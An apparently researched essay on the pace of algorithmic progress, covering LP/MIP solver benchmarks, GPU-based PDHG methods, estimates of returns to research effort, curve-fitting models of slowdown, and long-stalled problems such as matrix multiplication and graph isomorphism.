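| 10.0 | Nov 2022 | 10% | 13% | 24% |
| 12.0 | Nov 2024 | 2–4% | 13% | 19% |
| 13.0 | Nov 2025 | 0.6% | 8% | 16% |
| 14.0 | Nov 2026 | 23% | 26% | not given |

By comparison, Bixby reported that each of the six releases between Gurobi 1.0 in 2009 and 7.0 made integer programming 1.3 to 2.5 times faster. Gains were therefore much smaller by 2025, and almost zero for linear programs. Version 14.0 is an exception, with gains of 22 to 24 percent even in the simplex and barrier code. Gurobi bases these averages on an internal library of customer problems, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

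The company's long-run speedup figures should also be read with caution. Gurobi claims that version 13.0 is 92 times faster than version 1.1 on integer programs and 44 times faster on linear ones. Both figures use PAR-10 scoring and include only problems that took more than 100 seconds. The linear figure also compares one algorithm with several, because early versions ran only the dual simplex method by default, while versions since 5.0 run several algorithms in parallel and keep the first result.

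Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University has run independent solver benchmarks for more than two decades. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019) reproduces two tables from these benchmarks that include the same version of the open-source solver CBC, so CBC can serve as a baseline. Gurobi was 15.5 times as fast as CBC in November 2016 and 20.8 times as fast in June 2018, on nearly the same set of problems. That is a gain of about 20 percent a year, close to the average that Koch and colleagues found for integer programs over two decades.

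No such check exists for Gurobi's recent releases. At a 2018 conference, the company used Mittelmann's log files to claim that its solver was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress. The comparison covered 99 problems that Gurobi had selected from the 240. Gurobi retracted the claim and apologised, but IBM and FICO, which own CPLEX and Xpress, had their results removed. According to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, Gurobi withdrew in August 2024, and MindOpt, a solver from Alibaba, followed in December.

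The solvers still in the benchmark show little about the pace of progress. In 2023 Gurobi already solved 227 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 problems within two hours, which left only 13 that a better solver could add to the total. The leading solver still in the benchmark, the commercial program COPT, solved 212 in 2023 and 219 in early 2026, but the two tests ran on different computers.

Tuning can also distort the results. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2026) describes a repeat of the test with the rows and columns of each problem in a new random order, which doesn't change the mathematics. COPT and the open-source solvers SCIP and HiGHS got faster, perhaps partly because of newer versions, but the average time of Huawei's OptVerse rose from 117 to 173 seconds, most likely because it had been tuned to the old order.

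On this evidence, gains on CPUs slowed sharply for linear programs and moderately for integer programs. Any sign of a recovery in these gains in late 2026 comes from one vendor's unchecked figures.

### Why the older methods fit GPUs badly

A GPU has thousands of small processing units that perform the same operation on different data at the same time. The matrices in linear programs are almost entirely zeros. A supply-chain problem in Mittelmann's tests has 2.2 million constraints, 201 million variables and 403 million nonzero coefficients, so only about one entry in a million is nonzero.

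Factorising such a matrix is hard to do in parallel, because the program eliminates variables in sequence and many steps depend on the results of earlier ones. The nonzero entries are scattered through memory, so the processing units spend much of their time fetching data. Elimination also creates new nonzero entries, as it does with the grid equations for heat flow, and these can fill the memory. As late as 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs.

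Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector is much easier to do in parallel. Each number in the result depends on only one row of the matrix, so the GPU can compute the rows simultaneously. The matrix never changes, so its memory use stays constant.

### Primal-dual hybrid gradient, step by step

The primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) needs no factorisation. *Reinforcement Learning to Accelerate Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient for Linear Programming* (2026) traces it to a 2011 paper by Antonin Chambolle and Thomas Pock. The method keeps a plan and a set of prices for the scarce resources, and adjusts them in turn:

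1. For each product, compare its profit with the cost of its resources at the current prices. Make more of it if the profit is higher and less if it is lower, but never a negative amount.
2. Project the plan forward by assuming that it changes by the same amount again.
3. Raise the price of any resource that the projected plan overuses, and lower the price of any resource with some left over, but never below zero.

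Steps 1 and 3 each take one matrix-vector product. Suppose we start with no furniture and resource prices of zero, count money in hundreds of dollars, and multiply every adjustment by 0.1. Each of the first four rounds adds 0.5 desks and 0.4 cabinets, which brings the plan to 2 desks and 1.6 cabinets and uses 5.2 litres of varnish. The projected plan of 2.5 desks and 2 cabinets needs 6.5 litres, half a litre more than the workshop has, so the price of varnish rises from zero to $5 a litre. Because of that price, the plan grows slightly less in the next round.

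The plan eventually settles at 3 desks and 1.5 cabinets, with prices of $75 an hour and $50 a litre. At these prices, the resources for a desk cost exactly $500 and those for a cabinet exactly $400. The workshop's stock is worth 24 × 75 + 6 × 50 = $2,100, the same as the plan earns. No plan can earn more than the stock is worth at these prices, so this plan is optimal. Until the two amounts match, the difference between them, called the duality gap, shows how far the plan may still be from the best one.

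Plain PDHG can take very many rounds to reach high accuracy, because the plan and prices tend to circle the solution and approach it slowly. In *Practical Large-Scale Linear Programming using Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient* (2021), David Applegate and colleagues introduced PDLP, a version built for linear programs. PDLP keeps a running average of the plans and prices. When the points circle the solution, their average lies closer to it. From time to time PDLP restarts from the average or the latest point, whichever is better.

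*PDLP* (2025) gives restart rules based on a rescaled duality gap. The program restarts when this gap has fallen to a tenth of its value at the last restart. It also restarts when the gap has fallen by at least 10 percent but has begun to rise again, or when the rounds since the last restart make up at least half of all rounds so far. The one-tenth rule guarantees that the error keeps shrinking by a constant factor, so each additional correct digit takes roughly the same number of rounds. The program limits long runs because it rebalances the step sizes for the plan and the prices only at a restart, and a bad balance could otherwise stall progress for a long time.

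Later programs changed the scheme again. *cuPDLPx* (2025) uses a technique named after Benjamin Halpern that pulls each new point slightly back towards the starting point of the current run. This pull weakens over time.

### How fast the GPU solvers are

In early 2025 the GPU programs were still slower. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) cites a February 2025 Mittelmann benchmark in which cuPDLP-C, a GPU version of PDLP, took 2.3 times as long as the best CPU solver. The table shows Mittelmann's later results on 65 linear programs. Each entry gives the average time in seconds, with the number of problems solved in brackets. The H100 and B200 are successive Nvidia data-centre GPUs.

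| Program | Intel CPU | H100 GPU | B200 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | 25.3 (65) | 21.2 (64) | 15.1 (64) |
| cuOpt | – | 22.4 (62) | 18.0 (61) |
| cuPDLPx | – | 41.1 (61) | 26.3 (58) |
| HPR-LP | – | 64.3 (59) | 39.3 (54) |
| PDLP | 421 (50) | – | – |

The best GPU program was therefore 1.7 times as fast on average as the best CPU program, but it ran on much more expensive hardware and solved one fewer problem. The programs' relative speeds varied widely from problem to problem. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* calculates that a user who always picked the fastest program for each problem would need 31 percent as much time as the leading program, cuOpt.

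The speedup from GPUs depends heavily on the required accuracy. *H-PDLP* (2026), which presents another GPU solver, compares existing ones with Gurobi on the 49 public problems in Mittelmann's set. In the faster of two test settings, Gurobi's barrier method took 50 seconds on average and failed on four problems. HPR-LP, a GPU solver, took 7.8 seconds at a relative accuracy of 10⁻⁴ and solved all 49, but at 10⁻⁸ it took 22 seconds and solved 48. The speedup thus falls from 6.4 times to 2.3 times. Gurobi's four failures may account for part of the remaining speedup, because testers usually count a failure as taking the full time limit. For a company with costs of a billion dollars, an error of 10⁻⁴ could amount to about $100,000.

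*On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025), the paper behind the GPU method HPR-LP, reports a smaller lead, with HPR-LP 1.9 times faster than Gurobi on a set of large problems. NVIDIA reported that, at an accuracy of 10⁻⁴, its cuOpt beat a leading CPU solver on 60 percent of the problems that both solved and was more than ten times faster on 20 percent. Gurobi, however, found that CPU solvers were still ahead on most of its internal test problems. Each company's results favoured its own products, but both could be correct, because customers' problems may be smaller than those in public benchmarks.

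The clearest gains are on very large problems. Mittelmann ran four GPU solvers on twelve linear programs with between 67 million and one billion nonzero coefficients. Between them, the solvers solved eleven, the largest in 41 minutes. In 2009, a different problem with 104 million nonzeros had taken CPLEX 139 days on a CPU. Mittelmann gives no CPU times for the twelve problems, so the speedup at this size is unknown. No single solver solved more than eight of the twelve, which suggests that the new solvers are less reliable than the mature CPU ones.

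### Where CPUs are still ahead

PDHG produces a point near the best plan but usually not an exact corner, and moving from that point to a corner, called crossover, can take a long time. In April 2025, cuPDLP-C was 1.84 times slower than the best CPU solver when the benchmark required a corner. Gurobi, which added PDHG in version 13.0, recommends it for extremely large problems, especially if a low-accuracy solution is good enough.

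Branch-and-cut depends on exact corner solutions. Each branch adds a constraint to a problem the solver has just solved, and the dual simplex method can often get from the old corner to the new optimum in a few steps. An approximate solution is a much worse starting point, which is probably the main reason CPUs have kept a larger lead in integer programming than in linear programming.

A benchmark of 233 integer programs measures how quickly solvers find good solutions, and lower scores are better. Commercial CPU solvers averaged 0.0132, and cuOpt on an H100 scored 0.0651. The commercial solvers proved optimality in 180 cases and cuOpt in 57. But cuOpt is improving quickly. GAMS's *Expanding the focus introducing the mipfeas benchmark* (2026) reports that an update in April lowered its score on the same small GPU system from 0.0887 to 0.0426. On a B200, the updated version scored 0.0383,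 still about three times the commercial average.

GPU heuristics can also help with problems that CPU solvers have not solved. NVIDIA reports that cuOpt found better solutions than were previously known for four open MIPLIB problems. One of them, liu, is among the five problems from the library's 2003 edition that Koch and colleagues listed as still unsolved. Finding a better solution does not prove that it is optimal.

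### New headroom or an old idea

PDHG is mostly an old idea that became useful when the hardware changed. On a CPU, PDLP takes about 17 times as long as the best solver, even with its restarts, so CPU results alone would not have shown progress. In Mittelmann's tests, the GPU version, cuPDLP, took 47 seconds on an H100, compared with 421 seconds for PDLP on the CPU, and this roughly ninefold speedup made the method competitive.

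Better algorithms also contributed. Plain PDHG was ten years old when Applegate and colleagues added restarts, and most of the leading GPU programs build on their work. The April update to cuOpt halved its score on the same hardware (lower is better), although that test measured integer programming. Only gains of this kind count as algorithmic progress, and comparing a GPU program with a CPU program mixes them with the effect of the new chip. An experiment like the time-leap comparison of satisfiability solvers, run on an H100 and a B200, would separate the two effects. It would also help anyone using solver data to estimate returns to research.

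The slowdown on CPUs therefore did not show that linear programming was close to its limit. More likely, developers had largely exhausted the simplex and interior-point methods on the processors available, while a third method, PDHG, lacked suitable hardware. The only obvious lower bound is that a solver has to read the coefficients once, and PDHG often reads them thousands of times. Nobody has shown that so many passes are necessary, but there is also no evidence of how far the number can fall. If Gurobi's figures for version 14.0 are right, even the older methods on CPUs had more room to improve than their record up to 2025 suggested.

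## Telling a shortage of researchers from a shortage of ideas

When Bixby said that linear programming had made little progress since 2004 and needed more research, he assumed that there were still better methods to find. We can't tell from solver speeds alone whether he was right. Improvements can stop because the ideas have run out or because few people are looking for them, so a lack of progress isn't evidence of a limit without a measure of the research effort.

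Suppose two fields each became 10 percent more efficient over a decade. In the first, few people were at work, and the total effort since the field began rose by only 10 percent. In the second, total effort quadrupled. The returns to research, r, measure how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If effort quadruples and efficiency rises eightfold, r is 3/2, because effort has doubled twice and efficiency three times. In general, r is the logarithm of the factor by which efficiency grew divided by the logarithm of the factor by which effort grew, which gives 1 for the first field and 0.07 for the second. The first field would probably speed up if more people joined it, while in the second, quadrupling the effort again would bring only another 10 percent.

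### A model of how effort becomes progress

To estimate r for real fields, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. If A is efficiency and I is the research effort in a given year, then

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises, and θ sets the overall pace. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. With λ = 1 and β = 2/3, for example, r is 1.5, and quadrupling cumulative effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 4^1.5 = 8.

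A common shortcut for estimating r is to divide the yearly growth of efficiency by the yearly growth of effort. This works if both have grown steadily for a long time. But a field with a constant number of researchers also makes progress, and there the shortcut would give an infinite r.

### Chess has the best data

The Stockfish project keeps unusually good records. Its developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, which spreads test games over many computers. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed per day. They measured efficiency by converting Elo gains between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent computation, counting about 99 points as a doubling.

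They estimate r at 0.825 from 255 measurements, with a standard error of 0.15 (a 90 percent interval of roughly 0.58 to 1.07). At a constant rate of testing, each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 28 percent, while doubling the number of tests speeds it up by 31 percent. The project therefore needs about 2.3 times as many tests each time efficiency doubles to keep the same pace. The shortcut, dividing efficiency's growth of 55 percent a year by testing's 23 percent, would have put r at 2.4, almost three times too high.

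Even these data have weaknesses. The neural network behind the jump in 2020 was developed for shogi, and the test count leaves out that work. If a doubling of computation adds fewer points at higher speeds, as Hippke estimated, the fixed conversion from Elo understates the later gains and makes r look too low. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress partly causes effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside influence on effort that would let them correct for this, but found none.

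### Where one number has to carry the estimate

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of people who published in each field, as recorded in OpenAlex, a database of research papers.

| Field | Period | Data on efficiency | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 255 measurements | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
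| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | doubling every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubling every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | doubling every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Satisfiability | 1997–2018 | doubling every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

The equation has three unknowns, and random variation adds a fourth, so a single growth rate can't determine them. Erdil and colleagues therefore began with a very wide range of plausible values, from 0.03 to 37 for r, and used the one observed growth rate to narrow it. The intervals in the last four rows hold only if the equation is right, which can't be tested with one observation.

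The satisfiability estimate is the least reliable, because nobody measured the two-year doubling time. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the time-leap experiment's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the rule of thumb that hardware speed doubles every two years. But the experiment counted solved problems rather than measuring speed. In Grace's contest data, solving times fell by 19 percent a year, which implies a doubling time of about 3.3 years. With that figure, the shortcut gives an r of about 2.5 instead of 4.2.

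For linear programming, the main uncertainty is how much research effort went into the field. The published figures imply that the number of authors grew by 7 or 8 percent a year, so by that count the field wasn't short of researchers while solvers improved slowly. But many of these authors probably apply linear programming to problems in other fields, and the companies that write the leading solvers have little reason to publish. The interval is wide enough to include both a field that is nearly out of ideas and one in which more effort would bring large gains.

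The machine learning rows have a different problem. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, points out that the vision figure covers the computation needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure covers the amount of practice a program needs. Neither measures the computation needed to run AI researchers, which is what the r = 1 threshold for self-sustaining acceleration strictly concerns.

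Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same method to language models and got a higher estimate of r than for the other two AI fields. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the three central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models are the only field whose whole 90 percent interval, 1.07 to 3.21, lies above one. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI systems did all the research, r stayed at the average of these estimates and nothing else slowed the work. They add that r must eventually drop below one as AI approaches its limits, and that nobody knows how far off that is.

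Counting papers also misses ideas that come from neighbouring fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information past some layers of a network and came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a broader measure of effort would probably have grown more slowly, which would make the true r higher.

### Rising effort behind steady progress

Steady progress can also hide a steep rise in research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that the density of computer chips still doubled about every two years, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41.

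Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so it falls whenever effort rises and growth does not. This can happen at any value of r. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year and research effort by about 7 percent, and dividing the first by the second gives a rough r of 5. Erdil and colleagues estimate an r of about 0.25 for the whole economy. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but the return to extra research was about twenty times as high for chips.

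Erdil and colleagues also doubt that the economy-wide data show any effect of research. The two series rose so closely together that, for separating λ from β, 66 years of figures are only about as informative as three independent observations. The data cannot rule out that the measured effort had no effect.

The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, accept that growth per researcher has fallen, and find a 38-fold drop between 1935 and 2005 using their own measure of research spending. They dispute that researchers have become less productive, because the calculation assumes that research takes full effect immediately and keeps its value forever. In farming, a new crop variety can take decades to have its full effect, and then pests adapt to it. Suppose each year's research adds ten useful results, and a tenth of all results in use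 go out of date each year. The stock levels off at 100, when ten results are lost each year and ten are gained. Growth then stops, although every researcher finds as much as before.

How far this applies to algorithms depends on the kind of progress. A better growth rate keeps its value, but code tuned to one processor loses value when the next design arrives, as happened with sorting and the Fourier transform. The delays certainly occur in algorithms, as with PDHG, which became competitive only more than a decade after its publication. Dividing the solver gains of the 2020s by the number of researchers in that decade would therefore credit them with work done by earlier researchers.

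### Hardware as the source of ideas

Hanson's explanation for why algorithms kept pace with hardware is that faster computers let researchers test more ideas or adopt methods that need more computation. This assumes that there are always plenty of decent ideas. In his Overcoming Bias post, he found other explanations weaker. One is that both technologies are digital, but so are many that improve more slowly. Another is that better programming tools help both, but people in neither field give the tools much of the credit. If Hanson is right, cutting research funding would delay algorithmic gains only a little, because the next generation of machines would bring them anyway.

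If faster computers help mainly by making known methods effective at larger scales, new programs should lose much of their advantage on old machines. In the time-leap experiment, new satisfiability solvers solved 111 more problems than old ones on the 2019 computer but only 41 more on the 1999 one, so much of the gain depended on hardware, though a substantial part did not. If faster computers instead help mainly by letting researchers test more ideas, progress should track the computing power available for experiments, even when the programs run on old machines. The Stockfish data can't separate this effect from human effort, because the number of test games depends on computing power as much as on people.

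Leaving hardware out makes r look too high, since researchers get credit for gains that growing computing power made possible. Ho and Whitfill tried to correct for this with figures from OpenAI after 2022. Spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency improved about threefold. Weighting computation at two-thirds, its estimated share of research spending, gives an r of about 0.96. If the number of AI researchers grew while computation stayed fixed, only the remaining third would count, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates would fall to a third of their value, which would put them all below one.

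The size of this correction depends on whether extra researchers can make up for missing computation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data from AI companies. In the first, researchers could largely replace computation. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they could hardly replace it at all. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the question by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find.

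### Signs of neglect

The number of authors per year is the easiest sign to check. If that number rises while gains shrink, a shortage of researchers is probably not the cause, provided the count covers the people who improve the algorithms.

Funding is a weaker sign, because money doesn't always bring in new methods. The larger Hutter Prize fund attracted new winners, but the record improved by only about 1 percent a year.

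The clearest sign that a problem was short of researchers is a jump in progress soon after new people start working on it. The best example in theoretical computer science is integer multiplication, where the growth rate of the running time fell from n² to n log n log log n within about a decade of Karatsuba's discovery. Probably few people had studied the question systematically before computers existed.

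A good example from software is mixed-integer programming, where solver performance jumped when CPLEX's developers worked through the backlog of published cutting planes. The field had been short of people to turn published ideas into working code.

Matrix multiplication is an example of the same test applied to an exhausted method. Three researchers who had never held the record improved the exponent between 2010 and 2014, but together they reduced the work of multiplying million-by-million matrices by less than 4 percent.

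This test could apply to the 113 algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson collected. By Liu's count, about a fifth of them are still far from any proven lower bound. For each of these, the number of papers per decade would show whether researchers have tried hard and failed or have made little effort.

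## Fitting the curve: gradual slowdown or sudden stop

Good counts of researchers are rare, so people who want to know whether a field is near its limit often just extend the curve of its past results. Experience in older fields suggests that the shape of this curve usually doesn't show how much improvement is left.

### Four shapes

In the simplest pattern, efficiency grows by about the same factor every year. In a gradual slowdown, each gain is smaller than the last and the results seem to approach some value. Other fields make a few large steps and then stop. The rate at which running time grows with input size, n, often changes this way because the known rates take only a few forms, such as n², n log n and n, so a new method can reach the limit in one step.

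A smooth trend can also come from many sudden improvements. Suppose a benchmark has 200 problems, and each becomes ten times faster to solve once, at a random time within 20 years. About ten problems improve each year, and the geometric mean speed rises by a steady 12 percent a year, although no single problem improves steadily. Grace found this pattern in the satisfiability contests, where the overall gains came from widely varying improvements on particular problems. Such a trend may flatten because most of the problems have already had their one large improvement.

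| Case | Years | Shape | What followed, or what is known about the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 2013–2026 | steady percentage gains | no slowdown when measured in equivalent computation |
| Compressing Wikipedia | 2007–2024 | steady gains of about 1% a year | a file 19% smaller in 2026 |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | 1969–2024 | smooth deceleration | a drop to 2.25 in 2026 |
| 3-SAT, worst case | 1985–2011 | smooth deceleration | claimed algorithms below any fixed base, 2026 |
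| Integer multiplication | 1960–2021 | smooth deceleration | claimed growth rate slightly below n log n, 2026 |
| Linear programming on CPUs | 1988–2025 | smooth deceleration | a different method on GPUs |
| Fourier transform | 1965–2007 | one large step, then a few percent | claimed growth rate of n√(log n), 2026 |
| Comparison sorting | to merge sort | large steps, then nothing | proven limit on the growth rate |
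| Maximum subarray | 1977–1982 | large steps, then nothing | proven limit on the growth rate |
| Poisson's equation | 1947–1984 | large steps, then nothing | proven limit on the growth rate |
| Satisfiability solvers | 1992–2022 | many separate steps | limit unknown |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1991–2025 | many separate steps | limit unknown |

The Fourier transform entry is newer than the October manuscript, which claimed only a tiny saving. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, OpenAI published an algorithm on 24 November that needs about n√(log n) steps, and a proof that no linear circuit (a network that only adds inputs and multiplies them by constants) can do better. The main claims have Lean versions. For 1,024 samples, log n is 10 and √(log n) is about 3.2, so the new algorithm would need about a third as many steps if the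 constant factors were equal, which nobody has shown.

Growth rates stopped improving for good in the three cases with a proven limit. The Fourier transform had stopped just as abruptly, but its n log n bound held only under an assumption about the size of the constants. All four gradual slowdowns were followed by a further advance or a claim of one. This overstates how often new results break the fitted curve, because the 2026 claims were selected for success. thezvi reports that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, and the October release covered 372 families of them.

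### Drawing ideas at random

One simple model that produces a slowdown treats each new idea as a random draw from a fixed pool, with the field keeping the best so far. The tenth idea has a 1 in 10 chance of beating all earlier ones, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected number of records after N draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is 2.9 after 10 draws, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. Records become rarer even if the pool always contains a better idea.

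How much each record adds depends on how common better ideas are in the pool. If ideas 100 points better are always half as common, the best result rises by about 100 points each time the total number of draws doubles. With a constant number of draws per year, each further 100 points takes twice as long as the last.

If the number of draws per year grows by a fixed percentage, however, the total doubles at regular intervals and the gains are steady. Stockfish fits this model, since its progress was steady while the number of tests rose by 23 percent a year. Under this model, progress would slow if the number of tests per year stopped growing, even though the project would be no closer to a limit.

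The other model has a fixed limit, and the gap to it shrinks by a constant share each year. The table compares the two models. The random-draw column shows expected values for the pool just described. The fixed-limit column uses a limit of 594 points and a gap that shrinks by 4.7 percent a year.

| Year | Random draws, no limit | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 332 | 332 |
| 20 | 432 | 432 |
| 30 | 491 | 494 |
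| 40 | 532 | 532 |
| 60 | 591 | 570 |
| 80 | 632 | 585 |
| 160 | 732 | 594 |

Between years 10 and 40 the curves are never more than four points apart, which is less than the error in most measurements. An analyst in year 40 who fitted the second curve would expect at most 62 more points. If the first curve were correct, the field would pass that ceiling in about year 62.

Progress in a single field that followed the random-draw model would be much less smooth than the table shows. The field would set only one or two records between years 10 and 40, each adding 144 points on average. The curve becomes smooth when a benchmark averages over many problems that improve separately, so a smooth curve on such a benchmark is not evidence for the fixed limit.

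### Fitting the matrix multiplication exponent

The bounds on the matrix multiplication exponent are a good test case because the record is long and the number later changed a great deal. The exponent is already a logarithmic measure, so each fall of 0.01 saves the same share of the work, about 13 percent for matrices a million wide. Fitting curves to the 14 records from 1969 to 2024 gives these results:

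| Curve | Value in 2024 | Levels off at | Reaches 9/4 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, best fit to all records | 2.357 | 2.340 | never |
| Fixed limit, through the 1969, 1990 and 2024 records | 2.371 | 2.371 | never |
| Random draws at a constant rate since 1968, best fit | 2.365 | nowhere | about 2102 |
| Straight line from 1990 to 2024 | 2.371 | nowhere | about 3015 |

The bound actually reached 9/4 in October 2026.

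None of the curves describes the whole record well. The best fixed-limit fit typically misses a record by 0.08 and the random-draw fit by 0.09, so the data hardly favour either. By 2024, the best fixed-limit fit was also already below the actual record of 2.371. The second curve matches the recent records but misses the 1978 one by 0.36. Relying on the recent records gives a limit of 2.371, while using all of them gives 2.34. At n = 1 million, even the lower estimate implies about 3.5 times as many steps as an exponent of 9/4.

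Under the random-draw model, the burst of records after 2010 is more surprising than the twenty-year gap before it. A record set after k draws has a k/m chance of surviving until draw m. If draws had come at a constant rate since 1968, the 1990 record would have had a 52 percent chance of lasting until 2010, as it did, so the gap was weak evidence of anything. At the same rate, the expected number of new records between 2010 and 2024 is only 0.3, and there were six. For six to be likely, the total number of draws would have had to grow about 400-fold in those 14 years.

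A better explanation is that the six records refined one idea, since all of them started from Coppersmith and Winograd's computation. Fitting a curve to such records estimates how much further one method can lower the bound. For the laser method, that estimate was roughly right. In August 2026, Dupont and colleagues managed to lower the bound by less than 0.0002.

Grace wrote that a trend that is robust over a range probably continues outside it. That is reasonable as long as the method stays the same, but the slow trend in the exponent had held for 36 years when polynomial multiplication replaced the laser method.

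*Multiply n x n matrices in n^{2.371338} time*, an entry in an online list of open problems checked in August 2026, was more useful than any of the curves because it considered the laser method separately from the problem itself. It said little room was left inside the method and suggested analysing the next power of the Coppersmith–Winograd computation, which Dupont and colleagues did that month. It also listed possible routes outside the method, including a group-theoretic approach by Henry Cohn and Christopher Umans. *What the Machine Invented* later named a Fourier transform technique from their work as an ingredient in OpenAI's proof. The entry did not estimate when a breakthrough would come or how large it would be, and it is hard to see what data could have supported such estimates.

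The fitted limits were too high by 0.09 to 0.12. If OpenAI's lower bound is right, expert opinion was too low by 0.25. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often told him they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He doubted it, though he had no strong argument for a higher value.

Progress on the matrix multiplication exponent stalled near 2.37 because of the laser method, and it would have stalled there even if the true exponent were 2. Maier suggests that a true exponent of 9/4 would explain the stall. That would explain why nobody reached 2, but not why progress stopped at 2.37, because an exponent of 9/4 would still allow a fivefold reduction in operations at n = 1 million.

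### Data that separate the two models

A lower bound is the most useful evidence about the limit because it doesn't depend on past improvements. In August 2026, the known lower bound on the matrix multiplication exponent was 2 and the best method gave 2.371. The limit could lie anywhere in that range, and fitting a curve to past improvements could not narrow it.

For some rectangular matrices, the best growth rate can't fall any further, whatever the record of past improvements looks like, because it already matches the number of entries in the result. For the product of an n-by-m matrix and an m-by-n one, the laser method came arbitrarily close to that rate, n², for m up to about n^0.32. Amanov and colleagues extend this to m = √n, which raises the limit on m from about 85 to 1,000 when n is 1 million.

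For square matrices the matching bound is OpenAI's November claim. Until specialists confirm it, the proven range for the exponent is 2 to 2.25.

Counts of effort can distinguish the models when no lower bound exists, and a sudden change in effort would do this much better than decades of steady effort. Suppose the field in the earlier table increases its draws tenfold in year 40. Under the random-draw model, its expected gain over the next ten years is about 181 points, compared with 32 at the old rate. Under the fixed-limit model, it can never gain more than 62.

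Several methods reaching the same value can also point to a limit, but only if the methods are independent. Pass, Amanov and colleagues, and Doğan and colleagues all prove a bound of 9/4, but they all start from polynomial multiplication, so a shared restriction could explain the agreement. Even agreement between different methods can be misleading, as it was when the best text compressors finished close together in March 2026.

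Agreement between two results is stronger evidence when one is an algorithm that reaches a value and the other is an unrelated proof that nothing can go below it. OpenAI's two results have this form, since the lower bound comes from networks that test whether words are distinct. The match is less striking because the 9/4 bound had already been public for seven weeks when the lower bound appeared, and people looking for a proof usually aim at the known value.

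## Allowing for sudden advances in long-stalled problems

A fitted curve cannot predict when a stalled record will improve again, but past cases give some idea of how often this happens. Between 2002 and 2025, before the 2026 claims on matrix multiplication, integer multiplication and satisfiability, people made large advances on several problems that had been stalled for decades, with no known help from AI.

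### Six problems that moved after 19 to 50 years

In the table, networks have n points and m links, c is a constant, and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as the input grows. The growth rates leave out constant factors. The last column gives the number of years until the first improvement of any size.

| Problem | Old growth rate | New growth rate | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether an n-digit number is prime | n^(c log log n), 1983 | n^12, 2002 | 19 years |
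| Deciding whether two networks have the same structure | e^√(n log n), 1983 | e^((log n)^c), 2015 | 32 years |
| Maximum flow, few links per point | m^1.5, 1998 | m^(1+o(1)), 2022 | 23 years |
| Shortest paths, some lengths negative | m√n, 1989 | m log⁸ n, 2022 | 28 years |
| Shortest paths, no negative lengths | m + n log n, 1987 | m log^(2/3) n, 2025 | 38 years |
| Memory needed to repeat a t-step computation | t/log t, 1975 | √(t log t), 2025 | 50 years |

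By 1983 the best primality test that always gave a proven answer ran in slightly more than polynomial time. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one that runs in polynomial time, using a rule about polynomials. If a and p share no factor, the coefficients of (x + a)^p and x^p + a leave the same remainders on division by p exactly when p is prime. Comparing all p + 1 terms would take far too long, but they proved that, after a few simple checks, it is enough to compare the remainders when both polynomials are also divided by a short polynomial, for a modest number of values of a.

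Two networks have the same structure if relabelling the points of one gives the other. In 1983 Eugene Luks treated the possible relabellings as a group of permutations and broke the group into smaller pieces, but his method got stuck on groups that contain every reordering of a large set. *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time* (Babai, 2015) handles this case by testing small subsets to see whether the reorderings are real symmetries of the network. If they are, the program has found most of the answer, and if not, the test identifies points that differ from the rest, which the program can use to split the problem. *Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem* (Grohe and Neuen, 2020) confirms that nobody improved on Luks's general bound between 1983 and 2015. Harald Helfgott found an error in Babai's running-time analysis in January 2017, and Babai repaired it within days.

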